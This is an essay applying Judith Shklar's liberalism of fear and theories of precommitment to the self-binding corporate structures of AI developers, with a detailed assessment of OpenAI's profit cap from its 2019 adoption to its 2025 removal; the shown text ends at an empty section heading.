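# Whether self-binding corporate structures can satisfy liberal distrust of AI developers

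## What does the liberalism of fear ask of those who hold great power?

A self-binding structure is a legal arrangement by which a company limits its own later choices. Several AI developers have adopted one. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit, later capped its investors' returns, and still has a nonprofit that appoints its directors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave trustees with no financial stake in the company the power to elect most of its board. Both companies present these arrangements as reasons to trust them with a technology they describe as dangerous.

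Whether the grounds are good depends on what a sceptic may reasonably demand. The political theorist Judith Shklar (1928–1992) gave the name "liberalism of fear" to a strand of liberal thought that demands a lot. It holds that the first aim of politics should be to prevent cruelty and the fear of it, by dividing and limiting power. It follows that a society must check power whatever its holder's character or aims, a rule referred to here as liberal distrust.

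### Cruelty first

In *The Liberalism of Fear* (1989), Shklar compared her position with two more hopeful kinds of liberalism. In the liberalism of natural rights, which she associated with John Locke, government should protect life, liberty and property, and citizens are assumed to be sturdy enough to stand up for their claims. In John Stuart Mill's liberalism of personal development, a free society is valuable because it allows character and knowledge to grow. All three share the aim that every adult should be able to make "as many effective decisions without fear or ..." as the same freedom for others allows (quoted in Hall 2023, *Complacent and Conservative?*). Shklar thought the two more hopeful versions had lost sight of what most often defeats that aim.

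Shklar therefore began with the worst thing in politics, cruelty, and left open what the best might be. By cruelty she meant the deliberate infliction of pain, primarily physical and secondarily emotional, by the stronger on the weaker in order to get something. Fear of cruelty is almost as bad, because people who live in constant fear react instead of choosing, so a theory about cruelty is also a theory about freedom. This is also why she took "the weak and the powerful" as the basic units of political life, while other theorists had started from reasoning individuals or from friends and enemies.

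Shklar held that some officials will abuse their power, in small ways or large, unless something prevents them, and that the poor and the weak will usually suffer for it. She did not hold that all rulers are wicked. Kaufmann's encyclopedia entry, *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar*, traces the danger to the inequality of power in any political order. Replacing bad officials with better ones does not change that inequality.

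The remedy is institutional and includes "constant division and subdivision of political power", voluntary associations strong enough to resist both the state and private powers, and officials who may use force only through known legal procedures and in proportion to the threat. It also includes rights, which Shklar described in *Ordinary Vices* (1984) as legal powers, rather than gifts of nature, that citizens can use, alone or together, to defend themselves against threats backed by force. Such rights disperse power by giving some of it to the people at risk. This remedy does not require feeble government. Shklar accepted that every state coerces, and she allowed some cruelty, such as legal punishment, where it prevents greater cruelty.

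Much of the argument comes from the French jurist Montesquieu. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) he held that anyone who has power tends to abuse it, and that the cure is to arrange things so that one power stops another. Shklar, who wrote a book about him, adopted his view that power which is too concentrated is already on its way to despotism. James Madison applied the same idea to the United States in Federalist 51 (1788), one of a series of essays written to win support for the new constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote. Since they are not, he proposed to give the members of each branch of government both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. Elections would be the main control on government, and this rivalry an extra precaution. Madison's check works because the person who holds it stands to lose something if it goes unused.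 A veto would be ineffective in the hands of someone who owes his position to the person he is meant to stop.

Critics on the left find this too timid. Samuel Moyn, a historian of political thought, calls the liberalism of fear a complacent relic of the Cold War, and the historian Katrina Forrester argues that it narrowed what liberals felt able to hope for. Hall replies that protecting the weakest from cruelty and intimidation would require far more of existing governments than they have ever delivered. He seems right about Shklar's texts, but he does not answer the deeper complaint that a politics of prevention offers little guidance on what power should be used for. That gap matters little for the narrower question of how to restrain power.

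### Why good intentions earn no credit

In *Ordinary Vices* Shklar wrote that "no amount of benevolence can ever suffice" to protect an unarmed population from those who govern it. Kant had worried that people who put happiness first might choose a kindly despot over freedom, and Montesquieu had argued that a benevolent despotism was a contradiction in terms. Shklar granted that people might look forward to comfort without political responsibility, and might even be happy that way, but she said the liberalism of fear could not indulge the fantasy. She declares this more than she proves it, but her other writings and Madison's supply the reasons.

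Outsiders can see a ruler's conduct and hear what he professes, but they cannot see his intentions, and a well-meaning ruler and a patient schemer behave alike while restraint is easy. The ruler may not understand his own intentions any better. Shklar's *Putting Cruelty First* (1982) discusses Uzbek, the master of a harem in Montesquieu's novel *Persian Letters*. He is intelligent, enlightened and free of superstition, and he sincerely believes that the women who suffer under his orders love him, so even someone who could read his mind would have found a man convinced of his own decency.

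Intentions also change, because people form their resolutions under one set of pressures and must keep them later under others. Montaigne, the sixteenth-century essayist from whom Shklar learned to put cruelty first, distrusted soft-hearted men because he thought them unstable and quick to turn cruel. The problem arises even if he was wrong about temperament.

Even a leader whose character never changes eventually leaves office. As Madison wrote in Federalist 10, "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm." Any unchecked power that people concede to a decent holder passes to the next one, whom they may not have chosen and cannot yet judge. The same applies to companies, where a chief executive can resign or a rival can buy the firm.

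Zeal is the hardest of these for well-meaning people to accept. Montaigne and Montesquieu both took the Spanish conquest of the Americas as their great example of public cruelty, and the conquerors professed the gentlest of religions. Hypocrisy and cruelty, in Shklar's phrase, are "unified in zeal". Montesquieu described the Spaniards as reasoning that Christians could not treat human beings in this way, so their victims were not human beings. Their belief in a high purpose led them to redescribe what they were doing rather than stop. Greed has a stopping point, when cruelty is no longer profitable, but a sincere cause may have none. An organisation's stated purpose of benefiting humanity therefore does not exempt it from distrust, and might be a reason to look at it more closely.

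Douglass and Hall show in *Judith Shklar's Ethos of Skeptical Vigilance* that Shklar thought representative government depended on "a fine balance between trust and distrust", and that she expected probity and fairness from elected officials. She did not ask people to trust no one, which would make it impossible to live under a government or sign a contract. On Douglass and Hall's reading, danger starts when citizens put more faith in leaders' personal qualities than in the procedures that disperse power. They add that legal barriers need a public willing to be vigilant on behalf of others and to tolerate what it dislikes. So character affects how well a check works, but it cannot replace the check.

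### Assurance and domination

Liberal distrust therefore demands assurance, meaning a reason to expect restraint that does not depend on the power-holder's goodwill. A court that can strike down an order provides it, as does a rival who profits from exposing a misdeed. A promise provides it only if someone other than the promiser can enforce it, a problem that theorists of precommitment examine when they study how agents restrict their own later choices. Reputation falls between goodwill and enforcement. Montaigne suggested that a public review of each prince's deeds after his death might restrain princes who longed for fame, since it would give them a selfish reason to behave. He did not expect much of it, understandably, because a prince who was confident of flattering historians, or indifferent to them, would have felt no restraint.

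Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner revived a related tradition, republican theory, which starts from domination. A person is dominated when someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. Republicans give the example of a kind master, whose slave is still unfree.

People who fear abuse of power often also object to domination, but these are different complaints. Suppose a town's only employer can dismiss anyone for any reason but has never done so unfairly. Someone who fears abuse is concerned with how likely an unfair dismissal is and how much damage it would do, so good evidence that it won't happen weakens the complaint. Someone who objects to domination already has a grievance, because workers keep their jobs only as long as the employer allows it and so have reason to please him.

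Shklar is closer to the first complaint, but not far from the second. Hall follows the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that for liberals of fear, being unfree basically means being in someone else's power. Shklar also counted fear itself as an evil, so a power that nobody has yet misused may already do harm if people know that nothing prevents its misuse. Hall nonetheless warns against merging the liberalism of fear with republicanism. Some republicans see a well-ordered state as the citizens' partner, while Shklar doubted that "the people" could safely direct the state and wanted it constrained.

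The difference between fearing abuse and objecting to domination matters for any structure that a company can later dismantle. Someone who fears abuse might accept such a structure if the company is unlikely to dismantle it and would face high obstacles in doing so, but someone who objects to domination would still object because the public lives at the company's discretion.

### From governments to companies

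Shklar wrote mainly about governments. She thought states produce most of the fear that destroys freedom, because they command police, prisons and armies. But in a lecture at Colorado College in January 1991 she said the liberalism of fear should free people from "intimidation from either public or private agents", and she objected to concentrations of social power that leave people afraid of losing their work, health care or schooling. Hall concludes that liberals of fear should also be concerned with corporate power, while still putting state cruelty first.

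Shklar never extended her distrust to AI developers, and there are fair reasons to hesitate before doing so. A software company cannot jail anyone, its customers and employees can leave, and it is subject to legislatures and courts. These reasons weaken to the extent that people and governments come to depend on a handful of suppliers, or that a company's systems can do damage faster than a court can act. The analogy with the state is therefore a matter of degree and may fit some developers better than others.

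Shklar's own thought also offers a reason to hope that companies can restrain themselves. The obvious alternative is state control, which enlarges the power she feared most. She was wary of equipping officials to correct every private wrong, since an overbearing government might use the same powers. If a company's own legal structure could give real assurance, a liberal of fear would gain a check on private power without enlarging the state's. So if her distrust does extend to AI developers, it is important to know what their structures consist of.

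### How a company works

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person separate from its owners. It can own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name, and its owners normally risk only the money they put in. Its founding document is its charter, which in the United States the founders file with a state government, very often Delaware's. The charter states the company's purpose, the kinds of shares it can issue and the votes attached to each. It can be changed later. In Delaware, the board ordinarily proposes a change and the shareholders vote on it.

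Shares usually give their owners a claim on profits and a vote, but a charter can separate the two, so that one class of share has many votes and little claim on profits, or the reverse. Shareholders elect the board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. In an ordinary business corporation, directors owe a fiduciary duty to the company and its shareholders, meaning they must by law act with care and loyalty in the interest of those they serve, not themselves. Shareholders can sue if directors breach this duty, though courts seldom second-guess an honest and informed decision.

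An ordinary company thus already has many checks, several of which resemble those Madison described. But they protect investors from managers. People outside the company who fear what it may do have no vote and usually no standing to invoke the directors' duties.

A nonprofit is an organisation that may earn money but may not distribute its surplus to owners. It usually has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duty to its stated mission. If that mission is charitable, the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can go to court to protect it. A nonprofit can also own or control a profit-making company, so hybrid structures are possible.

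AI developers have used four main devices to alter the ordinary pattern:

- A profit cap is a limit on investors' returns, with any excess going to a nonprofit. OpenAI introduced one in 2019.
- Under nonprofit control, a nonprofit chooses the directors of a for-profit company. OpenAI has had a version of this since 2019. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, also owns part of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee has authority to halt a model's release.
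- A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those affected and a stated public benefit. Anthropic took this form when it was founded in 2021, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2023, and OpenAI's for-profit company in 2025.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects a majority of Anthropic's board, by means of a special voting share that Anthropic created for it.

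## When does a promise to restrain oneself become binding?

All four of these devices begin as a company's decision about itself, and Thomas Hobbes thought that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". He made this argument in *Of Civil Laws*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), to show that a sovereign, meaning the person or assembly that makes a country's laws, need not obey them. A sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him, and Hobbes held that a man who can free himself whenever he likes is already free.

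The argument depends on who can cancel the promise. Only the neighbour can release someone from a debt owed to him, but a person who makes a vow to himself is both debtor and creditor, so he can release himself. Hobbes applied similar reasoning to bodies that are supposed to check a ruler. He argued that anyone else who has the right to dissolve a parliament also has the right to control it, and therefore "to control their controllings". By this reasoning, a safety committee that a chief executive can disband restrains him only for as long as he tolerates it.

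Unlike Hobbes's sovereign, a company can bind itself, provided it gives someone else a right that it cannot take back. It is subject to courts and legislatures, so it can make contracts that a judge will enforce. It also consists of founders, directors, investors and employees who want different things, so a rule that some of them cannot change without the others constrains them.

In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes also called laws artificial chains, weak in themselves, which hold "by the danger, though not by the difficulty of breaking them". Corporate structures rely on both difficulty and danger, since amending a charter takes votes and time and may lead to a lawsuit.

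### Why anyone would want to be bound

A self-interested party can gain by exposing itself to such a danger. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a study of bargaining, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that freedom of action can be a handicap because the other side plans around it. In one of his examples, a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or else forfeit $5,000. Paying more than $16,000 would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept his price or lose the sale.

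The bet works only if a third party will collect on it and the seller knows about it. A bet with the buyer's brother would not convince the seller, because the brother might not collect, and a secret bet would expose the buyer to a loss without influencing the seller.

Schelling imagined a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to release his victim, but fears that the victim will identify him. The victim's promise of silence is worthless, even if sincere, because once free he will have reason to talk. Schelling's solution was for the victim to confess to a discreditable act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that each could expose the other. Schelling also noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of corporations. Nobody wants to be sued, but a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract, because it could not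 make a promise that others could rely on.

Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied contracts between firms, called such pledges hostages. Williamson (1985) was concerned with deals that tempt one side to cheat once the other has committed itself. If a supplier builds a factory that is useful to only one customer, that customer can then demand a lower price, and a supplier who foresees this will not build. The customer can reassure the supplier by putting up something it will lose if it breaks the deal, for example by paying for part of the specialised equipment. The hostage makes cheating less profitable and can compensate the supplier if the customer cheats anyway. Offering it is also some evidence that the customer expects to keep its word.

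A good hostage is valuable to the giver but of little use to the holder, who might otherwise be tempted to keep it. Williamson advised that a king who loves his two daughters equally should send the one the other side would find less attractive.

Williamson's firms protect themselves by refusing to deal until the safeguards satisfy them. The people whom an AI system might harm mostly take no part in its developer's negotiations with investors, so they cannot ask for a hostage, something the developer would lose by breaking its word. The developer chooses any safeguard it offers them, and outsiders have to judge afterwards how large that loss would be.

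### Ulysses and his crew

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wanted to hear the song of the Sirens, which lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew stop their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to untie him. The social theorist Jon Elster made this the model for a theory of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On his account, a person binds himself when he carries out one decision now to make it more likely that he will carry out another later. He must set something in motion in the outside world, so an inward resolution doesn't count. Doing this now must also be easier than resisting temptation unaided later would be. Elster and others extended the idea to constitutions, which a society might adopt in a calm moment to protect itself against its own later passions.

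In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster took back much of his earlier claim that societies can bind themselves through constitutions as individuals do. He now argued that constitutions mostly bind other people, as when a founding generation binds its successors or one faction limits what a rival can do in power. He cited the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster also doubted that every constitution has the power to bind, since there may be nobody outside the society to enforce it.

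Hobbes objected that a person bound only to himself can release himself. This is true of a captain who ties a knot within his own reach, but not of Ulysses, whose crew tied the knots and, with wax in their ears, could not hear him if he changed his mind.

Elster's correction need not count against corporate structures. A rule that binds other people can be quite effective, because those who wanted it have a reason to defend it. But the correction does mean that when a company announces that it has bound itself, outsiders should find out who lost an option. Founders who write a charter that limits future investors have restrained the investors, and may have increased their own freedom.

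The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised a different objection in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses knew in advance that the song would cause his later wish, but citizens who write a right into a constitution disagree in good faith about which rights people have and what those rights require. A later majority that wants a change may have thought about it carefully, and treating its view as a siren song assumes that the earlier view was correct. Waldron imagined a woman, torn between rival religious beliefs, who settles on one, locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key. If her doubts return and she asks for the key, a friend who refuses is taking sides in an argument she is still having with herself. A constitutional court also differs from a rope because judges must decide what the commitment means, so the citizens give up their judgment as well as their freedom.

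Waldron was defending the right of a people to govern itself. A company has no comparable right against the public, so his complaint about legitimacy loses most of its force here. But founders who write safety rules for a technology that does not yet exist will still get some of them wrong. Successors who want to relax a rule may have learned something or been offered a great deal of money, and outsiders will often be unable to tell which. A company can avoid locking in the founders' opinions by allowing any rule to change, but only with the agreement of someone who does not profit from the change. English politicians imposed a similar constraint on their kings in the late seventeenth century.

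### The English Crown after 1688

A ruler who wants to borrow faces Hobbes's problem, because nobody can easily make him repay. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that he can make his promise credible either by building a record of responsible behaviour or by accepting constraints that leave him no room to cheat. They thought a record alone had very rarely been enough.

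The Stuart kings, who ruled England for most of the seventeenth century, were unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. A year later he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8 per cent on its own authority, and it did not repay the lenders until 1628. James also sold the title of baronet for £1,095, promising to create only a fixed number. He then sold more, and by 1622 the price had dropped to £220. The courts offered limited protection, since judges served at the king's pleasure and the Stuarts dismissed chief justices who ruled against them.

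The kings had an obvious reason to behave better, because they would need to borrow again. North and Weingast explain why this was not enough. Reputation restrains a ruler who cares about the future, but one who may lose his throne in a war cares much less about it and will take the money now, when his creditors most need him to keep his word. Medieval kings also defaulted when they found another source of funds. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale and could lend to him instead.

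In 1688 Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and Parliament gave the throne to William III and his wife Mary. Under the settlement that followed, the Crown could no longer make law by proclamation, and it needed Parliament's assent to raise money or change the terms of its loans. Parliament also gained the right to audit the Crown's spending. Judges held office during good behaviour, so a king could no longer dismiss them for an unwelcome ruling.

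Several parties could enforce these terms, and each had its own reasons to do so. Parliament represented owners of wealth, including the kind of people who lent to the government. The Bank of England, which the government's lenders formed in 1694, handled the government's loans and would have had to stop its own payments if the government had not paid the interest. William also knew that opponents had dethroned two earlier kings. In return, Parliament voted him enough taxes to fight a major war against France.

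The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and to £54 million by 1720. Meanwhile, the interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to between 6 and 8 per cent at the end of the decade and 3 per cent in the 1730s. North and Weingast argued that lenders would not have supplied so much more money at falling rates unless they had come to believe the government's promises.

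They also considered why Parliament did not adopt the king's bad habits, given that "its motives were no more lofty than those of the Crown". Their main answer was that Parliament could not act alone, because only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could grant the money, and the courts were independent of both. Shklar took the same argument from Montesquieu, but hers concerned frightened citizens rather than creditors.

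Later historians have disputed much of this. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that the rates Britain paid stayed high and volatile for about four decades after 1688, and they concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run. Peter Murrell's *Design and Evolution* (2017) questions whether 1688 was a turning point at all, because many data series show that wide social and economic change was already under way.

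Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, accepted part of the criticism but defended the view that the Revolution was a break on other grounds. He argued that interest rates are a poor guide because lenders who distrust a king mostly refuse to lend, so no rate is recorded. England had no long-term funded debt before 1693, but had £1.2 million by 1695 and £29.6 million by 1715.

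Cox also thought that North and Weingast had picked out the wrong reforms. He pointed first to short grants of money. Parliament had given James II most of his revenue for life, but it gave William the customs duties for six months, then another six, then a year. Cox estimated that Parliament could threaten to end revenue worth about 7 per cent of James's annual income and about 69 per cent of William's. Parliament also won the power to block new loans. A power to block default would have been worth little, because whenever the taxes set aside for a loan fell short, either side could cause a default by refusing to agree to new ones. Parliament also learned to force out ministers, a more practical punishment than deposing a king, which risked civil war.

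The fall in interest rates is therefore weak evidence that a well-designed constraint wins trust quickly. The growth of borrowing is better evidence that the constraint mattered, though a large war also raised the demand for money in those years. According to Cox, the constraint mattered because someone else could cut off the Crown's money, often and with little harm to themselves.

The case is an awkward model for companies. North and Weingast wrote that Parliament's side had forced the new institutions on the Crown, "often violently", so others bound the Crown, which fits Elster's later view. The settlement also protected the people who held the veto, and a labourer with no savings and no vote gained much less from it. Similarly, investors' ability to enforce a company's promises to them does not by itself protect anyone else.

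### A lock of fixed strength

A simple calculation, with invented figures, brings out why a promise can hold for years and then fail. Let G be what a company would gain by breaking its promise, and C the cost of undoing the restraint, such as legal fees, votes and negotiations. Let L be the loss it would suffer if someone made it pay, and p the chance that someone does. The expected penalty is p times L, or pL. The promise holds while

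G < C + pL

In Hobbes's terms, C is the difficulty of breaking the bond and pL is the danger.

Suppose, in billions of dollars, that C is 2 and the company faces a 30 per cent chance of losing 10, so pL is 3 and the barrier is 5. If breaking the promise would gain the company 4, it keeps its word. Then the business grows tenfold, and the gain grows with it to 40. The promise now fails because the barrier is still 5, even though nobody at the company has become greedier or less honest and the document is unchanged.

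If nobody outside the company can enforce the promise, p is zero, the barrier drops to 2, and the promise fails even when the gain is only 4. Raising the penalty in step with the company's value is not enough in this example. If L also grows tenfold, to 100, pL is 30 and the barrier is 32, still short of the gain of 40. The promise would hold if the chance of enforcement also rose to 40 per cent, since the barrier would then be 42.

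C can also shrink. If changing a rule requires the consent of investors who would share in the gain, their consent becomes easier to obtain as the gain grows. A veto holder who gains nothing from the change does not become easier to persuade in this way, but may still tire of using the veto or lose the post.

The formula leaves out people who keep a promise only because they made it. There are many such people, and a company run by them may behave far better than the formula predicts. But an outsider who wants assurance cannot count on them, for the reasons Shklar gave against relying on a ruler's benevolence.

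### Five tests for a self-binding structure

These arguments and the English case supply five tests that apply to any developer's structure. Passing is often a matter of degree.

- Who can refuse? Parliament's most useful power was to withhold money before the Crown had it. A structure passes if some person or body that would not profit from a harmful act can stop that act before it happens.
- Who can undo the restraint? Hobbes's objection covers the repeal of a rule and also the dismissal of the people who apply it. To pass, a structure must require the consent of someone whom the restrained party can neither overrule nor replace.
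- Who can see? Schelling's seller had to know about the bet, and Parliament needed its audits. Passing means that people outside the management can learn the exact terms, and can check whether the company is keeping them without relying on the management's word.
- Who can enforce? In the illustration, a promise that nobody can enforce is protected only by the trouble of undoing it. It is enough here if an outside enforcer, meaning a person or body not chosen by the company, has both the legal right to make the company keep its commitment and a reason to use that right.
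- Did it hold when it was costly? James I paid the interest on his loan for one year, and a lender who judged him on that year would have been badly misled. A structure passes if, on a documented occasion, it made the company give up something that the company plainly wanted and could otherwise have had. Until such an occasion arises, it remains untested.

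## Did OpenAI's cap on profits restrain anyone?

OpenAI announced its profit cap in March 2019 and abolished it in October 2025, so the cap can be judged on its full record. OpenAI's founders had set up a nonprofit in 2015, funded by large donations. *Profit or Purpose?*, a Chicago Booth podcast on capitalism, recounts that by 2019 they had decided they needed far more capital than donors would provide. OpenAI (2019) said that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that surpasses human intelligence, benefits all of humanity, and it knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise that much money while serving that mission.

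OpenAI's solution was a limited partnership called OpenAI LP. The nonprofit was the general partner, which made the decisions, and investors and employees were limited partners, who put in money or work and shared the profits. The limited partners signed agreements accepting that the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's statement of principles, came before their financial stakes. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, this excess would be orders of magnitude larger than what it owed to investors and staff.

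### What a capped stake pays

An investor who put in $10 million could receive up to 100 times that amount, or $1 billion, as TechCrunch pointed out when OpenAI announced the scheme. The nonprofit would get nothing from this stake until the investor had received the full $1 billion. The table compares the cap with plain shares, assuming that the nonprofit owns 26 per cent (the portion it received in 2025) and the investor owns the rest.

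| Total earned by the stake | Investor, with cap | Nonprofit, with cap | Investor, plain shares | Nonprofit, plain shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times: $500 million | $500 million | nothing | $370 million | $130 million |
| 100 times: $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing | $740 million | $260 million |
| 500 times: $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $3.7 billion | $1.3 billion |

The cap gives the nonprofit nothing in an ordinary success and most of the money in an extraordinary one. With plain shares, the nonprofit would get something at every level of success, but the investor would keep most of the largest gains.

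The two arrangements pay the nonprofit equally at one point. If the cap is c times the investment and the nonprofit's shareholding is s, the capped arrangement gives it m − c when the stake earns m times the investment, and plain shares give it s × m. These are equal when

m = c / (1 − s)

With a cap of 100 times investment and a shareholding of 26 per cent, the nonprofit does equally well under either arrangement when m is about 135, and better with the cap above that. If the cap is 7 times investment, the break-even point falls to about 9.5, which a successful technology company could plausibly reach.

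The cap also means that investors gain nothing as returns rise from 100 to 500 times their investment, so they have no financial reason to press for riskier or faster growth in that range. Below 100 times, they want profit as much as any shareholder does.

### The caps nobody published

The 100x cap applied only to the first round, whose investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who sat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and said in 2019 that it expected the multiples to fall. Microsoft, which became its largest backer, was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019).

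The later caps seem to have been lower. The online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investments. Microsoft's plans also suggest a lower cap. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that documents from early 2023, made public in court, show a target return of $92 billion, about seven times the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had invested by then. Bloomberg describes the figure as a goal, so it may not have been the cap. Even a low multiple can be a generous limit when the investment is large.

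In 2023 The Information and The Economist both reported that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. The post, which lists both reports, says OpenAI had never discussed or acknowledged the change, so it remains unconfirmed. If it was real, a cap of 100 times the investment in 2025 would have reached about 250 times by 2030 and about 620 times by 2035, and the returns required before the nonprofit received any excess would have risen every year.

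### Why the cap went

By 2024 investors were making the cap's removal a condition of their funding. Reuters reported in *OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure* (2024) that a $6.5 billion funding round took the form of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. People with direct knowledge of the terms said the $150 billion valuation depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the cap. Later that month, sources in a second Reuters report, carried by Cyprus Mail (2024), said OpenAI planned to lift the cap and give Altman equity for the first time. The claim that the 2024 funding depended on restructuring is well supported, though by unnamed sources.

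Altman confirmed in May 2025 that OpenAI would remove the cap. He wrote that it had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied in his newsletter, Obsolete, that caps matter only if a company does extremely well, so investors would not fight to remove them unless they saw a real chance of reaching them. His argument is good but a little too strong, because venture investors make much of their money from rare, enormous successes and might object to losing even a small chance of one.

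Whether OpenAI had to remove the cap is harder to settle. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI said that many potential investors had declined to invest in recent rounds because of its nonprofit governance. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, replied that a limit of 100 times an investor's money did not really constrain fundraising. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, granted that future investors might insist on uncapped shares, but saw no reason to lift the limits on existing investors.

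Mowshowitz's distinction is persuasive if we consider only fundraising, since OpenAI didn't need to offer investors more for money they had already put in. But earlier investors did have bargaining power. Microsoft could block the restructuring, and other investors could potentially have asked for $26.6 billion back if it failed. Mowshowitz doubted they would, because few people who had bought in at a valuation below $200 billion would want a refund once the company was worth $500 billion.

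### What the nonprofit got in exchange

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the partnership's successor became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. All of them now hold the same kind of ordinary stock, with no cap on returns. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time.

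The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares at a set price. It pays out if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The number of shares grows with the price, by a formula OpenAI has not published. Like the cap, the warrant benefits the nonprofit only after extraordinary success, but it provides only some extra shares, while the cap gave the nonprofit everything above the limit. Lovely cited a report in The Information that the warrant could bring the Foundation hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached a value of $5 trillion.

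Microsoft's gain is easier to estimate. Fortune put its new stake at about $135 billion, more than ten times the $13 billion it had invested by early 2023. If its returns had been capped at nine times that investment, it could have received at most $117 billion. Its new shares were already worth more than that, and their returns had no cap.

Critics think the nonprofit gave up far more than it received. Mowshowitz put the loss above $250 billion, and thought a case could be made for more than $500 billion. He cited an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that capped investors could collect about $272 billion in total. On that figure, if OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, the cap would have left $728 billion to the nonprofit, against $260 billion from a 26 per cent stake. If it paid out only $300 billion, the cap would have left $28 billion, against $78 billion from the stake.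 The nonprofit would receive the same amount either way at a payout of about $370 billion.

Levine's figure is uncertain, and Mowshowitz thought it too low. The claims of investors who had joined since would also have pushed the crossing point higher. The critics' case therefore depends on OpenAI earning sums that few companies have ever earned, though OpenAI anticipated such an outcome in its 2019 announcement.

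Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, made the best case for the exchange in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). He wrote that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. Under the cap, it might have waited decades and received nothing. It had about $14 million at the start of 2025, so no large excess profit had reached it. By the end of that year, its interests were worth $167 billion, including $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The New York Times reported these figures from a tax filing on 1 December 2026, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025 and has announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks.

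The stake is probably worth more now. In November 2026 OpenAI raised about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). At that valuation, 26 per cent would be worth $325 billion. The true figure is likely to be lower, because OpenAI has raised well over $100 billion since the restructuring and issuing new shares reduces existing holders' percentages.

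### The cap under the five tests

The cap gave nobody the power to block OpenAI's decisions. It divided money after OpenAI had earned it, and the division was the same whichever models OpenAI trained or released. The nonprofit's board did have power over the managers, and tried to use it in 2023, but that power came from its control of the partnership and would have been the same without a cap.

Hobbes objected that a promise to oneself does not bind, because the person who made it can release himself from it. OpenAI's profit cap had the same weakness. Returns above the cap were owed to the nonprofit, which also controlled the partnership that owed them, so one board could act for both creditor and debtor. OpenAI had foreseen part of this problem. Its 2019 rules allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes and barred those directors from voting when investors' interests might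 conflict with the mission. But a director with no stake may still want the company to grow, and the board approved the new terms unanimously.

Microsoft and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could each have obstructed OpenAI's removal of its profit cap. Microsoft gained from the change, so its consent offered the public little protection. The attorneys general were better placed to refuse because they had no shares to gain. They negotiated for nearly a year and won conditions on safety and the nonprofit's control, but they allowed OpenAI to remove the cap. Their power came from charity law, which would have applied even if OpenAI had never called itself a capped-profit company.

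OpenAI announced the cap's first multiple, but outsiders had to piece together the later ones from an interview remark, press leaks and a lawsuit. Enforcement was also weak, because the public stood to benefit from profits above the cap but had no contractual right to them. It depended on the nonprofit to claim them and on the attorneys general to intervene if the nonprofit did not.

The cap survived for six years, but for most of that time OpenAI gave up little by keeping it, because returns were too small for the first investors to reach it. OpenAI's letter to California suggests that its structure did drive some investors away, although the company was asking for permission to change that structure and had reason to emphasize this. In 2024, when the company had outgrown the cap and a large sum of money depended on removing it, OpenAI began removing it.

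### Whose behaviour did it limit?

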